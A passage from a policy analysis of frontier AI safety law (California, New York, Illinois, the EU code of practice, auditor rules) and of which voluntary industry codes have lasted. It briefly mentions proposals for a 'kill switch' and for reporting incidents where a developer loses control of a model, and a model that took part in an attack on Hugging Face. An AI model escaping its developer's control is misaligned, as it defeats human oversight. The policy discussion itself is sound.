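| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who pays for administration | No fee on developers | Large developers, in shares | Large developers, in shares |
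| State duties that equivalent federal rules can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole Act, if the federal rules also require audits |

New York's most important addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. If developers respond with vague frameworks, New York's office might be able to demand more information without new legislation. But it has no clear authority to order a company to adopt a stricter threshold, because its power concerns implementing the Act and improving disclosure.

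In Illinois, a large developer must hire an auditor with demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's fee, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of documents the company has published, though the company may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on company premises. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

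In the example above, an Illinois auditor would probably find that the first company had skipped the outside test. The second company could still pass, since it followed the framework it had by then. Like the Accord's audits, the Illinois audit measures a company largely against its own plans, though auditors must also examine whether senior staff have the authority to carry out those plans.

It is unclear who will audit AI developers under the Illinois law. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Some groups evaluate frontier models, but testing a model for dangerous capabilities differs from certifying a company's compliance against accepted auditing standards. The Illinois law gives the profession less time to develop than the earlier California bill would have.

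A developer will rarely want a separate model or safety programme for each state, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as effectively a national standard. That is plausible for frameworks and incident reports. From 2028 Illinois may also set the national standard for audits, since a company can hardly limit an audit of its compliance to one state.

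### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on all developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

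The Act sets out the duties in general terms, and the code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer defines in advance which systemic risks it considers acceptable and proceeds with a model only if the risks fall within that limit. This is close to what 20 companies promised in Seoul, and it goes further than anything in SB 53.

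By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing lets a company rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act until official technical standards replace it. A company that has not signed has the same duties but must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta has not signed any of the code, and xAI has not signed the parts on transparency and copyright. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing does not fully protect a company, because a signatory can still break the Act.

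Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, carry out its own evaluation of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

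The arrangement resembles the European disinformation code, but the Act's duties are more specific, so a company has less to gain by leaving. A company that left would mainly lose an easier way to prove compliance. The code could also influence law elsewhere. The Illinois General Assembly considered a separate bill under which a developer could satisfy part of a state law by agreeing to be bound by the European safety and security requirements.

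### Who may audit an AI developer

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws concerning who may carry out AI audits. Neither requires a developer to have an audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the laws' authors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

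Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a compulsory register of auditors. According to Mondaq, from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that companies need to comply with California's AI laws. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the matter under review. It must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and keep its records for at least ten years.

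The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable ways to measure them. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The governor's office described the new audit standards as the country's first, but LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) records that Virginia had enacted a framework for verification organisations in April.

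SB 813 was originally much more favourable to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the summary of an early version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". It would have given developers a partial safe harbour and a strong reason to seek certification.

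Legislators removed the presumption, which would have given a certified developer the advantage from the start of a lawsuit. Under the final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and patients sued the developer, the developer could tell the court about its audit, and the court would decide how much that mattered. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But if the auditor had warned the company about the weakness that the criminal used, the audit could help the patients more than the developer.

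The final law therefore gives developers only a modest incentive to hire a designated auditor. Large developers will need an audit for Illinois from 2028 anyway, and SB 813 directs the agency to accept similar work done for other purposes where practicable, if it meets California's requirements. An audit done for Illinois could also help a developer in a California court if the auditor had followed California's standards.

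The idea behind these laws goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They worried that governments lacked the expertise and speed to regulate AI, while companies that regulated themselves would not answer to the public. In their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

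California has adopted only part of this scheme. It will designate private experts, but developers don't have to hire them, and the state has not set outcomes to judge them by. Without such outcomes, auditors could win business by being easy to satisfy. Clark and Hadfield's scheme depends on the government noticing when this happens, which would itself take expertise. Germany's media commission faces the same task with the private bodies it recognises.

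BSA, a trade association for software companies, made a related objection before SB 813 passed, arguing that a state scheme was premature and lacked adequate safeguards for the verifiers' competence and credibility. BSA has its own reasons to oppose regulation, but the Illinois audit raises the same concern about competence.

Auditors' independence may be harder to secure than their competence. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on the website of a California state senator's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. SB 813 allows a designated auditor to accept payment at reasonable market rates but forbids operational dependence on the company it assesses. It is not obvious whether free credits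 would count as permitted payment or forbidden dependence. Few non-profits could afford such an investigation without them, so a strict rule might leave the work to large accounting firms.

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that brought forward much of the timetable. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and its deadline for opening the register of auditors falls later that year. Newsom also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers, having them check companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verifiable "kill switch" for frontier models. He asked the experts to consider requiring reports of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model, which would address the gap in SB 53 described above.

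### Federal promises and federal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that this power might let the agency enforce the White House Accord. The FTC could easily bring a case against a company that announced an independent audit and never held one. In most cases, though, the agency would first seek an order against the company, and it could impose fines only if the company broke that order.

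The FTC's power to act against misleading claims is less useful for many of the promises in safety frameworks. The FTC has to show that a misleading claim was likely to matter to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer promised to pause training at a certain threshold. A company can also protect itself by promising less. The FTC opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026, which might clarify how far its powers reach, but it could end without a case.

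Cato also worries about how officials would use such a power. The Accord does not define "robust" controls, and a company cannot tell whether a good audit would protect it from legal action. Officials could therefore be lenient with one developer and harsh with another for the same conduct. The criticism is fair, and it supports a statute with defined duties and penalties, even though Cato broadly welcomes the voluntary approach.

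The main candidate for a federal law that takes up AI developers' commitments is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would widen developers' duty to report incidents. It would also require disclosures and audits covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop more advanced AI with few people involved.

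Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement even if Congress set a minimum standard without a general audit. If Congress instead barred states from regulating frontier developers at all, Illinois would lose that requirement. Developers have good reason to want one set of rules, but those rules might be weaker than the ones they already face.

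All three states let some federal rules take the place of their own, but Illinois will accept a substitute only if it requires independent audits of comparable strength. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A broad federal law could override all of these provisions.

The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and hold a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres heavily influenced their choice. Members of both parties have also formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

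Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. President Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Democrats also disagree about who should lead on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel because it would take work from their own committees. New state laws may come sooner, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. A federal law that set only a minimum would leave those states free to go further.

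### Whether the leading companies wrote the rules

Critics of these laws say the leading developers are writing rules to suit themselves. Some evidence supports this. The laws start from frameworks the companies invented, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. The Daily Herald reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, a safety group and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications and how it must protect confidential information. Legislators also delayed the starting date from 2027 to 2028 and stated that private citizens could not sue. In California, the working groups that advise on SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies.

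The text of these laws does not fit well with the usual charge that large companies want expensive rules to keep out small ones. Only developers with revenue above $500 million have to write a framework or pay for an audit. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, none of which should cost much compared with training. Most start-ups never train a model that large and have no obligations under these laws.

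The companies did not initiate all of this legislation. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A company may support a bill that others wrote only because it already does most of what the bill requires, though that doesn't make the requirements bad.

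The companies' influence is more likely to have weakened the laws than to have made them shut out smaller competitors. Successive drafts dropped an audit requirement in California, cut the maximum penalty by 90% in New York, and gave developers an extra year in Illinois. Governors and legislators had their own reasons to compromise, so the industry may not have obtained these changes. But they all reduced the burden on the largest developers and did little for start-ups, which the laws would barely have affected.

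Smaller companies have a stronger complaint about the future. Cato notes that they had no say when the Accord's signatories settled their commitments, although courts could come to expect every company to meet them. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If a company crosses the revenue threshold in 2029, its older rivals may already have decided what those practices are. New York's rulemaking office and California's working groups could give newer companies a say before then, but only if officials invite them and the companies can spare the staff.

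## Which conditions kept codes in place, and whether AI developers meet them

Eleven earlier codes have run long enough to compare.

| Code | What prompted it | Threat | Who enforced it | Outcome | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American securities dealers | New federal securities law in the 1930s | Direct supervision by the SEC | The dealers' association, under SEC review | Run by a designated private body | Hard to separate from the SEC's own work |
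| American film ratings | Court rulings in 1968 on what minors may see | State and local age laws | Cinemas | Retained | Children's success in buying R-rated tickets fell from 46% to 24% |
| American game ratings | Senate hearings on violent games | A federal ratings commission | The ratings board, console makers and shops | Retained | Children's success in buying M-rated games fell from 85% to 13% |
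| American television code | Complaints about programmes and advertising | Official reviews of programmes | The broadcasters' association | Ended | Thin |
| American television ratings | An Act of Congress in 1996 | Federal guidelines after one year | Networks, which rate their own programmes | Retained | Weak |
| British video ratings | An outcry over horror videos | Prosecution and a new law | At first nobody, later the courts | Run by a designated private body | The voluntary scheme missed the worst distributors |
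| European game ratings in Britain | Separate national labels | Ratings by the film board | At first shops, later trading standards officers | Run by a designated private body | No clear measure |
| British video on demand | A European directive | Direct regulation by Ofcom | An industry body, backed by Ofcom | Run by a designated private body, then replaced by public rules | Ofcom judged it adequate, then took over |
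| American nuclear operators | Three Mile Island | Federal training rules | Rival executives, the insurer and the NRC | Retained, and a regulator relies on it | A 1998 study linked it to fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| Responsible Care | Bhopal | Stricter chemical safety law | The trade association, weakly | Retained | 69% fewer accidents, but about 16% more toxic pollution |
| European disinformation code | Concern about false claims online | The Digital Services Act | Auditors and the Commission | Retained, and a regulator relies on it | Companies dropped 31% of their measures before the audits |

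Six of the eleven codes stayed in private hands, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often voluntary codes survive. Failed codes tend to leave fewer surveys, court cases and annual reports, so any collection of well-documented codes probably contains too few of them.

The cases also influenced one another. The head of the film studios' association led the group that modelled television's ratings on film ratings, and the same federal agency sent children to test sellers of both films and games. The three American rating systems are therefore closer to one repeated success than to three separate ones.

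### How other researchers chose their cases

Cusumano and colleagues say their cases are "not a random sample". They chose films, games, broadcasting and airline reservation systems because those industries had disputes over content, advertising or biased search results, much as digital platforms do now. Each industry had few competitors with similar businesses, and the government was threatening to step in. Earlier research had linked these conditions to success. Showing that the conditions matter would also require studying industries that lacked them.

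In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied voluntary agreements in European environmental policy, a technical field in which officials rely on industry's expertise. They found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Niclas Meyer describes an exception in intermodal freight transport, which combines road, rail and water. The European Commission's threat to legislate appeared very credible, and public bodies had a fairly large say in the private negotiations, yet the threat did not have the predicted effect. This one exception doesn't overturn Héritier and Eckert's finding, but it means a credible threat may not be enough.

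Newman and Bach (2004) compared self-regulation of online content and personal data in the United States and the European Union. They argue that governments in the two places use different tools to make firms act together, which produces "legalistic" self-regulation in America and "coordinated" self-regulation in Europe. Comparing the same subjects in two political systems is a better test than collecting examples of success, although both subjects come from the digital economy. The contrast fits AI fairly well so far, since California relies on its attorney general and the courts, and the EU on a code drafted in consultation with companies.

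### What separated the codes that lasted

A credible threat of legislation explains why industries adopt codes, but it explains less well why those codes last. Game publishers agreed on ratings within about seven months of a Senate hearing. But film ratings have survived for decades even though American courts made it difficult to write a law to replace them. A government may also carry out a credible threat, as Parliament did when it legislated on videos in Britain.

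The type of threat matters too. Cusumano and colleagues suggest that nuclear operators took the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more seriously than chemical companies took the two federal agencies that shared authority over them.

Voluntary codes are also more likely to last when an industry has only a few, similar firms. Nuclear operators fit this condition well. The chemical industry fit it less well, because it had some large companies that cared about their public image and many small ones with much less to lose. Having few firms was not enough to preserve self-regulation in cigarette advertising. In the 1960s the six major American manufacturers all adopted their trade body's suggestions, which included not sponsoring programmes aimed at young audiences. Children and young adults still made up a quarter of the audience for cigarette advertisements, and the average teenager saw more than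 100 a month. When a ban looked likely, the manufacturers offered to leave television and radio in return for immunity from antitrust law. Congress banned the advertisements anyway, and they disappeared from television in 1971.

The six cigarette firms were similar and could evidently agree, but they agreed on very little because a stricter code would have reduced their sales. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that self-regulation works when the threat is credible *and* the cost is manageable; if the cost is too high, firms would rather lobby or go to court. That conclusion explains the cigarette case better than the number of firms does.

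A gatekeeper is a business that can shut out firms that break the code. Hollywood's Production Code is the best evidence for this condition, because it worked while the studios owned the big-city cinemas and weakened after they had to sell them. A more recent example is Pornhub, a website for user-uploaded pornography. Cusumano and colleagues report that it did more moderation after Congress widened platforms' liability in 2018, apparently with little success. After the New York Times reported in December 2020 that the site carried videos of child abuse and rape, Visa and Mastercard said they would stop processing its payments. Within a week Pornhub allowed only verified users to upload videos, and it removed almost nine million of its 13.5 million videos. Senators introduced a bill at the same time, so pressure from the card companies may not have been the only cause.

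In *The New Self-Governance*, Maurer attributes almost all effective industry codes since the 1980s to the power of large retailers and manufacturers over their suppliers. His six examples range from coffee and tuna to artificial DNA. He argues that competition among large buyers makes them answer to consumers. But he took his examples from the best-studied codes, which probably include few that failed unnoticed.

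The American television code does not fit the pattern. Advertisers had to follow it to get onto the networks, yet it ended after the Justice Department sued. A gatekeeper's power to exclude firms makes a code effective, but it can also make the code look like a conspiracy against competitors. An undemanding code can survive without a strong gatekeeper, as Responsible Care has for decades.

Codes probably last when someone with power over the firm can see a breach, whether or not the public can. In games, the Federal Trade Commission could send a 13-year-old into a shop to check for breaches. The nuclear operators' institute keeps its grades secret from the public, but rival executives and the insurer see them and can make a badly run utility suffer. More scrutiny can also lead firms to promise less, as some platforms did before the first audits of the European disinformation code.

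Legal barriers to state control have the clearest effect on who runs a code. American courts struck down laws that relied on private film ratings or banned sales of violent games, while Britain gave legal force to private ratings for videos and later for games. The products were nearly the same, so the difference in law probably explains much of why the outcomes differed. Nuclear power is the exception, because the industry's institute kept most of the work of training operators even though no court stopped the government from taking it over.

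This protection has a drawback. Cusumano and colleagues cite a study by Ryan Lampe and Shaun McRae that compared American film ratings with those of government regulators abroad. The American raters were more lenient towards violent films that appealed to teenagers, which is consistent with a preference for higher revenue.

Finally, a private body is vulnerable if a regulator can do its work. Ofcom already had staff who assessed programmes, so it closed the British body for video on demand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had its own inspectors, but it kept relying on the industry's institute, which had experienced operators and already had programmes in place at every plant. A regulator therefore has much to gain by taking over only when its work closely overlaps with the private body's.

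### Whether one accident would hurt every AI developer

AI developers might police one another because an accident at one company could hurt them all. If one company's model caused a disaster, legislators would be unlikely to write rules for that company alone.

Courts could add to the pressure. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, February 2025) explains that in negligence cases, courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Once most developers test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, for example, a developer that skips the test is in a weaker position if someone sues, even if it never promised to run one.

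This gives a company a good reason to match its rivals, but a weaker reason to improve on them. Developers could also keep the legal standard low by all doing little, as the cigarette companies did with their advertising code. A negligence claim also comes after the harm, when a small company may be unable to pay.

Racing between AI developers works against voluntary codes, for much the same reason that Maitland gave in 1985. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which responded to employee protests in 2018 by promising not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but argues that a company can usually withdraw such a promise with few consequences unless the public and governments are paying attention.

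AI developers meet the condition of small numbers, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But they are much less alike than nuclear utilities were. Some keep their models on their own computers, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. New companies can also enter. A newcomer has a smaller reputation to protect and may need to take risks to catch up, so an agreement among the current leaders could give it a chance to gain on them.

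The threat of government rules is stronger than when Wildeford wrote, because three American states have passed laws on frontier developers and the EU can now fine them. But regulators have less time to learn than they did in other industries. Wildeford notes that airlines developed voluntary standards over decades before those standards became the basis of federal rules.

### Gatekeepers, hidden breaches and open models

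Cloud companies are the most plausible gatekeepers for AI, because most developers rent at least some of their computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for these companies to check who their customers are, keep records and help enforce rules. It also rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use trained models. The technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial use.

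The ratings show only that the basic technology exists, and they assume that the company running the model cooperates. The scheme also works poorly for open models, which people can run on their own machines. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a cloud company can refuse to host the model but cannot recall the copies.

Cloud companies also have a conflict of interest, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power and develop their own AI models. Airlines once had a similar conflict. By the early 1980s, 80% of American travel agencies used reservation systems owned by airlines, and these usually showed the owner's flights first. Other airlines could pay to reduce the bias, but Cusumano and colleagues report that the fee rose from 25 cents to three dollars per booking. A cloud company with its own models might likewise apply a safety code more strictly to its rivals. If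 the cloud companies agreed with each other to refuse a customer, they could also face the kind of antitrust claim that ended the television code.

Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a safety framework or appointed an auditor, but they usually cannot see whether it skipped a test or ignored a warning from its staff, which matters much more. Evaluators working inside the companies can detect some of these breaches, but not all.

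Social media companies have found one way to cooperate without exposing much of their business. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database of digital fingerprints, which let a company recognise a terrorist image or video that another had already found. By 2021 it covered about 250,000 images and 50,000 videos. Each company could dispute another's entry and decide for itself what to remove. But 15 human rights groups complained in 2020 that outsiders could not see what the database contained, so they could not properly check it for mistakes.

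AI developers could share warnings about dangerous misuse in a similar way. Cusumano and colleagues point out that cooperation on terrorism and child abuse was easier than on hate speech because nearly everyone agreed on what to ban. Developers probably agree that a model should not help build a biological weapon. They agree much less on how much risk justifies stopping a training run, and a promise to stop one would cost them more than any other promise.

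### Law and official expertise

AI developers have no legal protection like that of American film and game ratings. A rule on testing a model for dangerous capabilities is closer to a rule on training reactor operators than to a ban on violent games. A developer might still argue that a duty to publish its safety plans is compelled speech, but winning would not necessarily stop the government from requiring capability tests.

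Federal preemption could create a different legal barrier in the United States. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers and set few rules itself, far fewer laws would compete with companies' own frameworks. Congress could later reverse preemption by passing another statute, which it could not do with a constitutional ruling.

Cusumano and colleagues think most governments lack the skills and resources to monitor fast-changing digital platforms, and governments are probably even less equipped to monitor frontier AI. Private experts will therefore probably do much of the inspecting, but that does not mean the rules are likely to stay voluntary. The securities dealers' association and California's planned AI auditors both put private expertise under public authority.

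### A model of safety promises in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model to test whether safety promises can hold in a race. Two teams compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs money and takes longer. An unsafe team is faster by a factor of *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

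In their main example, an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the chance of disaster is 60%, their formulas give these average earnings per round.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe team earns | 61 | 31 |

Each team earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, they earn 31 each, compared with 51 each if both are safe.

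The conflict depends on the level of risk. Leaving aside the small payments during the race, two unsafe teams reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe teams but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is therefore better for the pair when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which here means a risk above 33%. A team that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe chooses safety only when 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or the risk is above 78%, because a safe team earns almost nothing if its rival is unsafe. Between 33% and 78%, simulated teams that copy their more successful peers mostly end up working unsafely, although safety would be better for both.

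One remedy is to slow down any team that works unsafely. This can help in the middle range of risk, but it also discourages fast work at low risk, where speed is worth the danger in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to promise to work safely, and an agreement takes effect only if both do. If a team then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A team that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty.

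Promises with penalties reduced unsafe work in the middle range of risk without discouraging it at low risk. In the lower part of the middle range, the best strategy was to promise safety, keep the promise, punish cheats who broke theirs, and work unsafely against anyone who refused to promise. A team that refuses therefore never races against a slow rival. It earns about 31 in the example, while two teams that keep their promises earn close to 51 each. However, some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

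This makes the competitor clauses in AI developers' frameworks look somewhat better, because a company that reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless is following part of the winning strategy. But the strategy also requires penalizing cheats, and no developer can slow down another that breaks its word. The agreement in the model is also binding, whereas a real developer can rewrite its promise before breaking it.

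Several other assumptions favour promises. The model assumes that every breach is noticed, which is a serious weakness when applied to AI. It also has only two teams, and Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups for future work. With six developers, one newcomer that refused to promise might lead all the others to relax their safeguards. The results also apply to a short race, in which the final prize is worth far more than anything the teams earn on the way.

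The model's most troubling assumption is that a disaster harms only the unsafe team. This is why, in the model, unsafe work with a 30% chance of disaster can be the better outcome for society. If a disaster could kill people outside the two companies, the acceptable risk would have to be far lower. The companies' interests would then begin to conflict with society's at a much lower risk, where the companies have even less reason of their own to be careful.

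### Accidents on a different scale

The same problem limits the comparison with earlier codes. If a ratings board mislabels a game, a child may see something unsuitable, but the board can correct the label. Even industries with deadly accidents have usually been able to learn from them. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. The state then passed its first dam safety law.

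He doubts that AI will always allow this, because a failure could spread worldwide before anyone contained it. People dispute how likely such a failure is, but even a small chance changes what a code has to achieve. Game ratings count as a success although 13% of the children in the last survey could still buy an M-rated game. If the safeguards that keep a model from helping to make biological weapons failed at the same rate, the result could be disastrous.

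Nuclear power is the closest comparison on this point, since its code was also meant to prevent rare and severe accidents. But federal inspectors also contributed to the industry's safety record.
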